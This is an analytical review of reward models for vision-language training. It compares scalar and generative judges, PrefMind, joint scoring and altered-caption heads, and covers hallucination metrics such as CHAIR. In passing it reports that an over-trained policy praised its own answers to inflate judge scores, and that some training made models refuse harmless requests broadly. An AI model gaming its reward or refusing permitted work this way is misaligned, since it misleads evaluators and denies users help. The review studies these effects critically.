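Zhou and colleagues tested the scores on MLLM-as-a-Judge, which includes more than 5,000 answers that human experts rated from 1 to 5. They measured the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

| Judge | Without grouping | With grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.38 | 0.41 |
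| Supervised training | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Grouping helps every judge, and it helps the one trained by reinforcement learning the most. Without grouping, that judge does no better than the untrained model, which makes sense because it was trained only on pairs.

The improvement from 0.37 to 0.43 is too large to be sampling error, which is about 0.01 for a correlation based on 5,000 answers. The lead of 0.02 over the untrained judge is less certain. Even the best correlation, 0.43, is modest, since it means that the judge's scores account for about 18% of the variation in the human ratings.

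A larger group should help further, because each answer is compared with more others. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of answers per question, using Qwen2-VL-7B as the policy, and measured performance on three benchmarks. Performance rose almost linearly with the number of answers when they used the trained judge with grouped comparison, but only slightly with a scalar reward. They suggest that the scalar model's errors on the extra answers offset the benefit of a larger group.

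The improvement requires more computation. Going from five answers to ten raises the number of comparisons from 10 to 45 when each pair is judged in only one order, while a scalar model goes from 5 passes to 10. The experiment gives both methods the same number of answers but doesn't equalize their computation. A developer with a fixed amount of computation would need to know whether the scalar reward catches up when the computation it saves is used to train the policy on more questions.

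### Results on seven benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained four policies: the 2B and 7B versions of Qwen2-VL, which had no instruction tuning, and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct. A 3B judge supervised the two smaller policies, and a 7B judge supervised the two larger ones. Five of the seven benchmarks test helpfulness, including MIA-Bench, which has 400 images with complicated instructions. The other two test safety. MM-SafetyBench tests whether an image can lead the model to produce harmful content, and MSS-Bench contains requests that are safe or unsafe depending on the image.

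In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues claim an average improvement of 18.1%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. The published scores don't reproduce the 18.1%, either in points or as a relative increase. The 28 gains (four models on seven benchmarks) average 14.7 points, and the total score rises by 26%. The 5.3 does match the average gain, in points, from PPO and GRPO with a scalar reward, so the like-for-like comparison is 14.7 points against 5.3, which is still a large lead.

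This table gives the average gains in points, calculated from the published scores because one of the printed gains for the scalar model is five points too low.

| Training method | All seven benchmarks | Without MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, scalar model | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| PPO, scalar model | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, scalar model | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| GRPO, untrained judge with grouping | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| GRPO, supervised judge with grouping | 9.5 | 5.1 |
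| Generative RLHF-V | 14.7 | 10.3 |

MM-SafetyBench accounts for 40% of Generative RLHF-V's total gain and about 86% of the gain from PPO and GRPO with a scalar reward. Almost any preference training helps a lot on this benchmark. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, starts at 31.95 and reaches 83.14 with a scalar reward and 91.96 with Generative RLHF-V. Excluding the benchmark lowers all the averages but barely changes the difference between Generative RLHF-V and the PPO and GRPO baselines, which is about 9.4 points with or without it.

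Training the judge seems to matter more than switching to grouped comparison. Replacing the scalar reward with grouped comparisons by an untrained judge adds 2.6 points under GRPO, and training that judge by reinforcement learning adds another 6.9 points.

Generative RLHF-V has the best score in 25 of the 28 cases, so the claim that it consistently surpasses the baselines is slightly too strong. Two of the exceptions involve Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On MM-SafetyBench, PPO with a scalar model reaches 76.59 and DPO 75.09, compared with 74.91 for Generative RLHF-V. On MIA-Bench, DPO reaches 81.55 and Generative RLHF-V 79.86. In the third, the 3B model scores higher on LLaVA-Bench-Wilder, a test of everyday visual conversation, when trained with the supervised generative judge than with Generative RLHF-V.

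The averages also combine different scales. One LLaVA-Bench score is relative to a reference answer and can exceed 100, while MM-Vet scores can't. Language models score most of the answers, and they may favor the same kinds of answers as the training judge. A later section describes an over-trained version of the policy that praised its own answers, which raised its LLaVA-Bench scores.

### A less favourable test

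In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared Generative RLHF-V with several other methods, including their own, PrefMind, on newer Qwen3-VL models. They took their training pairs from the same two datasets that Generative RLHF-V originally used. The table shows each method's change in average score over eight benchmarks, relative to the starting model.

| Training method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
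|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +3.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| PPO, scalar model | +2.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| GRPO, scalar model | +4.3 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Generative RLHF-V | −0.8 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| PrefMind | +2.4 | +2.4 | +3.5 |

Generative RLHF-V beats GRPO with a scalar reward at 4B and 8B, but does worse than PPO with a scalar reward at every size. On the six benchmarks that the two papers share, it improves the 8B model by an average of 1.4 points here, far less than the 10.4 points that Zhou and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the original paper.

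Part of the difference may come from the starting models. In the original results, the average gain was 16.9 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 9.7 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so stronger starting models seem to gain less. Zou and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method, and their version of the judge may be weaker than the original. Its average accuracy on preference pairs was 6 to 8 points below their scalar model's at all three sizes. Still, in the *BaseReward* experiments described earlier, a scalar reward was also at least as good for training a policy. The large lead over scalar rewards in the original paper may therefore not hold for other judges and policies.

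The new test also raises doubts about safety scores. The SIUO benchmark scores safety and effectiveness separately, using requests whose image and text are each harmless alone but harmful together. GRPO with a scalar reward raised the 4B model's safety score from 43.7 to 70.7 but cut its effectiveness from 92.2 to 24.0. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model learned to refuse too broadly. Generative RLHF-V had a similar effect on the 2B model, raising safety from 43.1 to 73.7 and cutting effectiveness from 49.7 to 18.0. Its effects on the 4B and 8B models were much milder.

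A gain on MM-SafetyBench could likewise come partly from needless refusals. Zhou and colleagues give one example in which the Generative RLHF-V policy avoids such a refusal. A user asks how someone could use a washing machine to copy the dollar bills in a photograph. The policy trained with a scalar reward refuses in one sentence, while the Generative RLHF-V policy explains that the picture is probably a pun on money laundering and that a washing machine can't copy money. The second answer is better, but one selected example can't show how often the policy refuses needlessly.

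### Training the judge and the policy together

In Generative RLHF-V, the judge stays fixed while the policy changes. PrefMind instead trains both at once. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Generator that will become the final policy and a Critic that judges answers. For each human preference pair, training goes through these steps:

1. The Critic writes a critique of the two answers and chooses one.
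2. The Generator reads the critique, but not the choice, then writes a correction and makes its own choice.
3. The Critic reads the correction and chooses again.
4. If the Generator's choice and the Critic's second choice both match the human label, the Generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer.
5. The Critic compares the new answer with the original preferred one, in random order, without being told which is new. The result determines the Generator's reward for writing.

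Each choice earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. When the Critic corrects an initial mistake, it gets an extra 0.5, and so does the Generator if its own choice was right. When the Critic abandons a correct choice, it loses an extra point. The Generator loses two points if its own choice was right but the Critic changed to the wrong answer. The Generator's bonus and penalty favor corrections that help the Critic. To counter position bias, training runs these judgements in both orders and adds 1 if both results are right.

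There is only one new answer per discussion, so PrefMind has no group to average over. It subtracts a running average b of past rewards instead, with a separate average for each kind of output:

b ← 0.9 · b + 0.1 · (mean reward in the current batch)

The method first requires six judgements of the original pair, with three steps in each of two orders. It then needs only one comparison to score a new answer, which moves much of the computation from scoring new answers to learning from old ones.

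Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which the Generator answers the question directly and the Critic compares its answer with the human-preferred one. This version gained 1.8, 2.1 and 1.8 points at 2B, 4B and 8B, compared with 2.4, 2.4 and 3.5 for the full method. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require the Generator to receive the discussion or start from the preferred answer. Comparing against a good human-approved answer may be useful in itself, and it avoids comparing every pair in a group.

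The discussion has mixed effects. During training of the 4B model, the Critic's second choice was less accurate than its first, so the Generator's corrections sometimes led it to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Giving more weight to judging in the Generator's training raised both models' accuracy by more than a point, but the Generator's answers improved less. Zou and colleagues conclude that better judgement alone doesn't guarantee better answers. Using one shared model for both roles also worked poorly, with a gain of only 0.4 points at 4B.

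Training the Critic alongside the policy should help it keep up with changes in the policy's answers, but the human labels cover only the original pairs. The Critic gets no training signal from its comparisons of new answers, so it must still extrapolate when it rewards them. The differences between methods are also fairly small given the size of the tests, one of which has only 60 questions and another 218. GPT-4.1 scored the answers on benchmarks that needed a model as judge.

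### Judging all the answers at once

A developer could avoid pairwise comparisons by putting all the answers in one prompt. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma et al., 2026) tested this with generative judges on 240 questions about images, each with four answers ranked by people. GPT-5 picked the best answer 87.1% of the time with six pairwise comparisons per question and 87.5% with a single prompt. R1-Reward's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 40.0% with the single prompt, where guessing would give 25%. Both R1-Reward and the judge in Generative RLHF-V learned from pairs, so they may not work well with longer lists.

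Yang and colleagues built a scalar model for this purpose. Their model reads the image, the question and all N answers as one sequence, with a special token between the answers. A score head then produces a number at the end of each answer. The loss is

−log [ exp(r_best) / Σ exp(rᵢ) ]

where r_best is the score of the answer that people ranked first. If the best of four answers scores 2 and the others score 1, 0 and 0, the fraction is 0.61 and the loss 0.49. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

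Each answer's score can reflect the answers before it but not those after it. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers during training to discourage position bias. Shuffling doesn't guarantee that the scores stay the same when the order changes, and a single pass scores the answers in only one order, so it can't average scores across orders.

The joint model saves time by processing the image or video only once. With four answers, it was up to 3.9 times as fast on videos and about twice as fast on images as scoring the answers separately. The saving is smaller for images because the answers make up more of the input, and the joint model still has to process all of them.

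The effect of joint scoring on accuracy depends on the base model. Yang and colleagues compared joint and separate scoring on six benchmarks, using the same 73,000 training examples for both. With Molmo2-4B, an open vision-language model, joint scoring averaged 64.8% and separate scoring 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were much closer, at 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring did better on all three benchmarks of image pairs, including VL-RewardBench (67.4% to 63.6%). Joint scoring did better on the tests with four answers, which are closer to what GRPO requires.

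The final Molmo2 model, trained on 436,000 examples, averaged 82.2% across the VL-RewardBench categories. The version trained on 73,000 examples averaged 62.1%, so the high score comes largely from the additional data. Like DT2IT-MRM's training data, the full training set shares sources with the benchmark's hallucination pairs.

Yang and colleagues then trained Molmo2-4B with GRPO on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four answers to each. Joint scoring raised its win rate on WildVision, a test based on real user requests, from 54.6% to 60.2%, while separate scoring raised it to 55.8%. On LLaVA-Bench, the score rose from 92.4 to 97.0 with joint scoring and fell to 91.6 with separate scoring. Joint scoring did not substantially lower results on 24 standard short-answer and multiple-choice benchmarks.

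They attribute the difference to the comparative reward, but the two runs compared also used different training settings. The joint run updated all the language model's parameters, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The separate run updated only a small set of added parameters, with half the learning rate and a KL coefficient of 0.02. It was the most stable of four attempts with separate scoring, none of which used the joint run's settings. In another of the four, the policy ended up answering every question with exclamation marks. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the failures, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of joint scoring.

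Joint scoring takes by far the least compute to reward a group of answers, but it gives no written reasons. Yang and colleagues timed it on groups of up to 16 answers but measured its accuracy only on groups of up to four.

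## Effects on hallucination

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly test helpfulness and safety, so a policy can do better on them and still describe objects that aren't in the image. Measuring hallucination requires separate tests of the reward model and the policy. The reward model is tested on detection, meaning whether it prefers an accurate answer to a hallucinated one. The policy is tested on how often it hallucinates, either after training on the reward or after the reward model has picked among its answers.

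A reward model that detects hallucinations well doesn't necessarily lower the policy's hallucination rate. Given a question about the rider of a parked motorcycle, the reward model may easily rank "there is no rider" above "a man". But if every answer the policy samples gives the rider a gender, there is no accurate answer to choose. Long captions are harder still, because each may contain several small errors and the reward model has to identify the caption with the fewest.

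Early work tried to base the training signal on better information about the image. In factually augmented RLHF, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model human-written captions to check answers against. In RLHF-V, annotators corrected the wrong segments of an answer. Chen and colleagues describe this as more efficient than ranking whole answers for fixing fine-grained visual errors. RLAIF-V then used open-source models to produce the feedback, so developers relied less on commercial judge models.

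### Counting invented objects

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a 2018 measure, counts objects that a caption mentions but the photograph doesn't contain. It uses photographs from COCO, a collection in which human annotators marked objects from 80 everyday categories.

Suppose one photograph shows a dog with a frisbee, and the policy writes "A dog catches a frisbee near a bench." For a second photograph it writes "A cat sleeps on a couch", which is correct. The two captions mention five objects, and only the bench is invented. CHAIR has two versions:

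CHAIRi = invented mentions / all mentions = 1/5 = 20%

CHAIRs = captions with an invented object / all captions = 1/2 = 50%

CHAIR checks only whether the objects a caption mentions are in the image, so it misses many other errors, such as calling a blue frisbee red. A policy can also lower CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, by writing shorter captions, since mentioning fewer objects leaves fewer chances to be wrong.

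### Spotting the hallucinated answer

VL-RewardBench's hallucination split is the usual test of detection. The table combines figures from Chen and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues in *MSRL*.

| Reward model | Output | Accuracy on the hallucination split |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | Reasons, then verdict | 85.7% |
| MSRL, 4B | Reasons, then verdict | 80.5% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Number | 79.8% |
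| Gemini-3-Pro | General model as judge | 78.9% |
| MSRL, 8B | Reasons, then verdict | 78.2% |
| VL-MDR | Number from weighted dimensions | 75.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Reasons, then verdict | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | General model as judge | 67.6% |

R1-Reward's lead probably isn't real, because its accuracy on the whole benchmark fell to 50.8% in the *DT2IT-MRM* rerun described earlier. Its hallucination score must have fallen too, since that split makes up 60% of the benchmark and a score of 85.7% on it would give 51.4% overall even if every other answer were wrong.

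Excluding R1-Reward, the best scalar and generative models score about the same. The standard error of a score near 80% is about 1.5 points on 749 pairs, so the difference between 80.5% and 79.8% is within the standard error. The models also differ in training data and base model.

Wang and colleagues removed those differences by training a scalar and a generative baseline on the same multimodal preference pairs. With a 4B base model, the scalar baseline scored 66.8% and the generative one 65.4%. With an 8B base model, they scored 75.6% and 74.5%. The scalar baseline scored higher both times, but by less than the sampling error.

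The two baselines are best treated as tied, and comparing them doesn't test the effect of written rationales. According to the *MSRL* supplement, neither baseline learned from rationales, because the labelled data had none. The prompt template calls for a description of the image, feedback and a comparison before the verdict, but the supplement doesn't specify whether the generative baseline wrote these during the test.

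The full MSRL judge writes reasons, and it beats the generative baseline by 15.1 points at 4B and 3.7 at 8B. But it was also trained on far more data, including 400,000 text-only preference pairs for reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues left out the text-only stage at 8B, accuracy on the hallucination split fell from 78.2% to 73.4%, just below the generative baseline. The scalar baseline did not have this extra data, so the full judge's lead can't be attributed to its written reasons.

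The reasons a generative reward model gives for its judgements can be unreliable. In one published example, a user asks what protects a building from the people outside, and both answers mention a barrier. The MSRL judge marks down answer B on the grounds that the image does not support its assumption that the building is historic. Yet the judge describes the building as historic in its description of the image a few lines earlier.

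Overlap between training and test data can also inflate detection scores. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that 326 VL-RewardBench pairs overlap with the RLAIF-V training set. Models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of those pairs right, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it, but had no lead on the remaining pairs. VL-MDR's training data also include RLAIF-V, so its 75.2% score may partly reflect memorization.

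### A scalar head trained on altered captions

Li and colleagues trained a scalar reward model without human preference labels. They took human-written captions of web images and made a worse copy of each. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". They treated the original as preferred and the altered copy as rejected.

The underlying Qwen3-VL model stays frozen, and training adjusts only a linear head. The score is

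s = w · (average hidden state over the answer's tokens)

where w is a list of learned weights, 2,048 of them for the 2B model. The hidden states come from an intermediate layer, four to twelve layers below the top depending on the model. With the 4B model, reading the last layer instead lowered accuracy on the hallucination split from 77.4% to 70.0%. Li and colleagues chose the layer using Multimodal RewardBench, so human labels did play a small part.

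Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to eight pairs of original and altered captions at a time, and compares every original with every altered caption, for 64 comparisons. In the smaller of two training sets, 65% of the altered captions differ from the originals in words for colour, number, size or position. The rest have an ending taken from another caption, have their sentences reordered, or are complete captions from a different image.

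A simplified model explains why altering a caption works better than borrowing one. Suppose that a share η of captions is correct, whatever the image. If every rejected caption comes from another image, the ideal score is, up to a constant,

log [ p(caption | image) / p(caption) ]

For a correct caption, η appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. For an incorrect one, 1 − η cancels in the same way. The captions with the red and blue fences therefore get the same score, and the head learns only that the caption should be about horses and a fence. If the rejected caption is an altered copy, the topic is the same on both sides, and the ideal gap between the correct and incorrect versions is

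log [ η / (1 − η) ]

With 90% of the originals correct, the gap is log 9, or about 2.2. Training can therefore tolerate some mistakes in the original captions.

The experiments fit this account. A model trained only on borrowed captions reached 99% on its own training task but 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model. The heads trained mostly on altered captions scored between 76.2% and 81.0% on the hallucination split, and the 32B model scored highest. This is about the same as Skywork-VL Reward, with a small fraction of the training compute.

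The test may suit this method unusually well because some of the split's pairs come from POVID, whose rejected answers also contain deliberately inserted errors. The 32B head scores only 47.5% on VL-RewardBench's general questions.

Li and colleagues also used the same 32B model as a generative judge. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the judge averaged 64.6% over four tasks, and the scalar head averaged 59.9%. They compared the two only on this benchmark, where three of the four tasks involve generated or edited images, so the results do not show which design is better at spotting hallucinations in text.

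### Equal benchmark scores, different detection

Two reward models can have the same benchmark score but differ in how well they detect hallucinations. Li and colleagues showed this using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They ranked altered captions by how much the change lowered the CLIP score, then trained one 2B head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest.

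The two heads scored nearly the same on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 60.3% and 59.7%, so those results alone give a developer no reason to prefer either one. On the hallucination split, the head trained on the large drops scored 78.4% and the other scored 72.0%. The order reversed on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the head trained on the large drops scored 56.8% and the other scored 63.4%.

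The reason the heads differ is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, and these captions average 150 words. For 43% of the pairs, the change comes after CLIP's limit and the CLIP score doesn't drop. The small-drop group comes from these pairs, so its changes are late in the caption but may not be hard to see in the image. The gap may partly reflect where in a caption each head learned to detect errors.

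### Choosing among a policy's own captions

To test whether detection helps a policy, Li and colleagues used best-of-N selection. Qwen3-VL policies with 2B and 8B parameters each generated 16 captions for every prompt in two sets of 500 COCO prompts. The table gives the average CHAIRs over the four combinations of policy and prompt set.

| How the caption was chosen | Captions with an invented object | Chooser's accuracy on the hallucination split |
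|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.1% | |
| 8B head trained on altered captions | 39.7% | 76.5% |
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 37.1% | |
| 2B head retrained on the policies' own errors | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| Best possible choice | 7.7% | |

The 8B head detects hallucinations fairly well on the benchmark, but the captions it chooses are no better than randomly chosen ones and slightly worse than those from greedy decoding, in which the policy always takes its most likely next token.

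A further test suggests why. Li and colleagues added copies of captions with a planted error to the caption groups, and every scorer ranked the original above its copy at least 93% of the time. But the two scores differed by only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation within the group. The head can detect a changed word when two captions are otherwise identical, but ordinary differences between captions change its score by about as much.

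The kind of error probably matters too. Most of the changes made to the training captions involve colour, number, size or position, and CHAIR counts none of these. A head could learn to detect these changes and still have little effect on CHAIR scores.

Training a head with human captions as the preferred examples and the policy's captions as the rejected ones made results worse. The head scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, and 42.3% of the captions it chose contained an invented object. It had apparently learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when a model wrote all the candidates.

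### Retraining on verified errors

The successful head learned from comparisons between the policies' own outputs. For captions, a program used CHAIR to find which candidates mentioned objects that were not in the image. For questions with known answers, it checked whether the output was correct. Li and colleagues paired correct and incorrect outputs for the same prompt, which gave 3,462 pairs, about 30% of them captions.

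The retrained head's choices scored 5.1 points lower on CHAIRs than greedy decoding (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). They scored 7.0 points lower than random selection, which is about 22% of the reduction a perfect chooser would achieve, so most of the avoidable hallucinations remain.

The 5.1-point figure may be slightly too high, because the training pairs came from the same candidate pools as the test. A version of the head trained without the second set of caption prompts reduced CHAIRs on that set by 4.1 points, compared with 6.3 for the full version. The 4.1-point figure is safer, although that version still trained on other COCO captions with the same kind of label.

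CHAIR was also used both to label the training data and to evaluate the results. The head may have learned to choose captions that mention fewer objects, which would lower CHAIRs without making the descriptions more faithful in other ways. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the chosen captions are as informative. The method needs no preference labels, but CHAIR depends on the objects people marked in COCO.

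Although selection improved, the retrained 2B head was less accurate on VL-RewardBench than the head it replaced. Overall accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, and accuracy on the hallucination split fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. According to the abstract, accuracy fell on every reward benchmark, but it rose slightly on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, from 53.3% to 53.9%.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Li and colleagues continued training the 4B model's altered-caption head on verified pairs instead of starting again. Its overall VL-RewardBench accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.0%, and its hallucination accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The published caption results are for the 2B head, so it isn't known whether the 4B version also chooses better captions.

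Altered-caption heads can still help when answers are short. On 500 hard questions about COCO photographs, the 8B policy's most common answer was right 66.8% of the time. Choosing the answer with the 2B head raised this to 77.6%, and with the 8B head to 74.0%, although the 8B head is slightly better on VL-RewardBench. An untrained model that chose the answer to which it assigned the highest probability got 76.0%, so training the head added little.

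The retraining method also worked on generated images, where a program checked each image for the requested objects, colours, counts and positions. On 160 difficult prompts, an image chosen at random from 12 passed the check 76.5% of the time. Choosing with an 8B head trained on verified pairs raised this by 5.4 points, with a wide confidence interval of 0.5 to 10.3 points.

### Training the policy to hallucinate less

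Selection does not change the policy. Li and colleagues also trained the 2B policy with DPO on three sets of its own outputs. For one set they used the verified labels, for another they paired the outputs that the 8B head scored highest and lowest, and for the third they paired outputs at random as a control.

| Training pairs | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
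| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |
| Verified | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |
| Chosen by the 8B head | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |

CHAIRs fell by 3.4 points with random pairs, slightly more than with verified labels, even though random pairs contain no information about which answer is better. Part of this drop may be chance, since each CHAIRs figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The head's pairs gave the lowest CHAIRs, but they also made captions 7% shorter.

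Li and colleagues conclude that the labels add little. But verified pairs lower CHAIRi by a full point, while random pairs barely change it. Shorter captions don't automatically lower CHAIRi, so this is some evidence that the labels help. Still, a lower CHAIRs after DPO can't be attributed to the reward model without a random-pair control.

Chen and colleagues compared scalar and generative judges as sources of DPO pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They tested the policies on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test from Sun and colleagues where higher scores are better. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 3.2 before training.

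| Source of the pairs | Type | Accuracy on the hallucination split | MMHal-Bench after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | Generative | 38.3% | 3.9 |
| UnifiedReward | Generative | 58.6% | 4.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Generative | 72.5% | 4.2 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | Scalar, after a critique | 50.5% | 4.1 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Scalar | 65.3% | 4.1 |
| VL-MDR | Scalar | 75.2% | 4.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Scalar | 79.8% | 4.2 |

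The best generative judge matches the best scalar ones. Unlike in the caption experiments, judges that detect hallucinations better tend to produce better policies, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the seven judges. But the effect is small. LLaVA-Critic does worse than chance on the hallucination split and still produces a gain of 0.7, compared with the largest gain of 1.0. Without a random-pair control, it's hard to tell how much of the gain they share comes from the judges rather than from DPO itself.

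Neither experiment used a generative judge's scores for reinforcement learning. Generative RLHF-V did, but none of the seven benchmarks Zhou and colleagues used is a dedicated hallucination test, and a case study can't establish a hallucination rate. Their judge often rewards detail, as in the ice-cream example, and a more detailed answer gives the model more chances to invent an object. Measuring CHAIR on the policies before and after training, and reporting caption length alongside it, would show whether the trained policies invent more objects.

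## Whether learned principles generalise beyond the training data

The altered-caption heads in the previous section could detect a planted error but often couldn't pick the best of a policy's own captions. What they learned on one kind of data didn't carry over to another. Principles are supposed to avoid this problem. A judge that has learned "don't state what the image doesn't support" should be able to apply it to new photographs and questions. A judge that has learned to prefer longer answers will do well only where longer answers happen to be better.

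Unfamiliar data can differ from the training data in several ways. A new dataset has the same kind of task but different images, answers and annotators. A new task changes what the judge compares (generated images instead of answers, for example) or what counts as better (safety instead of helpfulness, for example). A new modality changes the kind of input, as when a judge trained on text assesses answers about photographs. High accuracy after any of these changes may mean that the judge has learned principles, but it can have other causes.

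### Three unseen preference datasets

Zhou and colleagues trained a scalar model, a supervised generative judge and a reinforcement learning judge on helpfulness pairs from Align-Anything. All three started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which also served as an untrained judge. They measured pair accuracy on three datasets that none of the judges had trained on: BeaverTails-V, the LLaVA-Critic data, and the pairs without ties in MLLM-as-a-Judge.

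The generative judges did better than the scalar model, and the reinforcement learning judge did best. It scored 78% on BeaverTails-V, 79% on LLaVA-Critic and 68% on MLLM-as-a-Judge, compared with 79% on Align-Anything itself. Some datasets have easier pairs or cleaner labels than others, so the judge may have lost some of its ability on the first two datasets even though its scores there were close to its Align-Anything score.

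Zhou and colleagues claim an average accuracy gain of 20.4% on unseen data but don't name the baseline, which is probably the scalar model. The judge's three scores average 75%, so a gain of 20.4 percentage points would put the baseline at 54.6%, barely better than guessing, and would mean the scalar model hardly generalised. If the gain is relative, the baseline would be 62.3%, which would mean the scalar model generalised moderately.

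The untrained judge is a better baseline than the scalar model for testing whether learned principles generalise. It writes criteria in the same format as the reinforcement learning judge, so its accuracy measures what the starting model can do before it learns from the labels. The reinforcement learning judge beats it on all three datasets, so training helped beyond Align-Anything.

The datasets differ in how closely they resemble the training data. Zhou and his co-author Jiaming Ji helped to build both Align-Anything and BeaverTails-V, so the two datasets may share annotation conventions. GPT models helped to produce the LLaVA-Critic data, so a high score on it partly reflects agreement with GPT.

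BeaverTails-V is still an interesting test because its safety labels may favour an answer that refuses an instruction, whereas the Align-Anything annotators valued following instructions. A judge that had learned only to reward following instructions should do poorly on it. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct had probably already learned a good deal about harmful requests, and reinforcement learning may just have made it better at using that knowledge.

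### Supplying the principles

Zhou and colleagues also tested giving the judge principles stated by people. In one experiment, they added each dataset's annotation principles to the judge's output as a hint, only at test time. The untrained and supervised judges became more accurate, but the reinforcement learning judge became less accurate.

They suggest that the reinforcement learning judge already writes criteria that suit each pair, so a general list interferes. This is plausible, but it is in tension with the claim that the judge infers the annotators' principles. If it had inferred them, an accurate statement of them should be redundant, not harmful.

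The format of the hint could also explain the drop. During training, the judge always wrote its own criteria at this point in the output, so a ready-made list is unfamiliar whatever it contains. One could check this by giving the judge its own criteria, reworded by another model. If accuracy fell by a similar amount, the format would explain the drop.

In the other experiment, Zhou and colleagues supplied principles throughout the judge's training. The table compares this version with the normal one.

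| Test data | Principles supplied in training | Judge writes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Align-Anything (training source) | 83% | 79% |
| BeaverTails-V | 73% | 78% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 76% | 79% |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 63% | 68% |

Supplied principles raised accuracy by 4 points on the training source but lowered it by an average of 4.3 points elsewhere. Policies trained with the supplied-principle judge also scored lower on all five helpfulness benchmarks, by 1.4 to 8.2 points. In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, this judge applied the supplied list rigidly, while the normal judge wrote criteria for the particular answers it was judging.

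These differences are fairly small. With 1,000 pairs in a test, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies near 78% would be about 1.9 points, so the 3-point gap on LLaVA-Critic could be chance. Losses on all three unseen datasets are less likely to be chance, although the experiment seems to have compared only one training run of each kind.

How to interpret this result depends on the prompt used for the unseen datasets, which Zhou and colleagues don't specify. If the prompt still contained the Align-Anything principles, the judge was applying a helpfulness standard to safety labels, and the 5-point loss on BeaverTails-V is unsurprising. If it contained each new dataset's own principles, the judge had become bad at following a new standard, which would be a more serious failure.

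In either case, the comparison is good evidence that a judge transfers better when training does not fix the criteria in advance, but weaker evidence that the criteria themselves are responsible. Training with a fixed list of criteria could also make the judge worse at reading unfamiliar images or comparing unfamiliar answers, which would lower accuracy in the same way.

### From text to captions to images

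*MSRL* is about transfer to a new modality. Human preferences between text answers are plentiful, while preferences that involve images are scarce and expensive. Wang and colleagues therefore teach the judge to compare answers in text first, and bring in images gradually:

1. **Text.** The model imitates 40,000 written judgements, then trains by reinforcement learning on 400,000 text-only preference pairs. It earns 1 point for the right format and 1 for the right verdict. The vision encoder stays frozen.
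2. **Captions.** GPT-5 describes the images and videos in about 19,000 multimodal pairs, and the judge trains on the descriptions instead of the pictures. It gets an extra 0.2 for naming the type of task. Some text-only pairs stay in the mix so that the judge doesn't forget the first stage.
3. **Distillation.** The caption-trained judge writes several judgements of each pair with the caption in view. The method takes the majority verdict, throws out judgements that disagree with it or have the wrong format, and keeps the most confident of the rest. The model then learns to produce the caption and this judgement from the picture.
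4. **Images.** The judge trains by reinforcement learning on about 20,000 pairs with the original pictures and videos.

For the motorcycle question, the caption might be "a motorcycle parked on an empty street". A judge that can compare text answers should prefer "there is no rider" after reading this caption. Distillation then teaches the judge to write its own caption, so that it can compare answers about a photograph in the same way.

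Wang and colleagues treat captions and distillation as a single stage but tested removing each one separately. The table gives the 8B judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench. The average also includes the hallucination split, which the previous section covers.

| Version | General instructions | Reasoning | Average of three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.4% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| No text stage | 62.7% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
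| No caption training | 73.2% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| No distillation | 72.4% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| No final image stage | 70.8% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Generative baseline | 57.2% | 68.2% | 66.6% |

The text stage matters most. Without it, the average falls by 7.1 points, and accuracy on general instructions falls by 12.7. Each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 7.1-point loss is too large to be sampling error, but the 1.6-point loss from leaving out caption training may be. Removing the text stage also removes the 40,000 written judgements, so the loss can't be attributed entirely to the lack of reinforcement learning on text.

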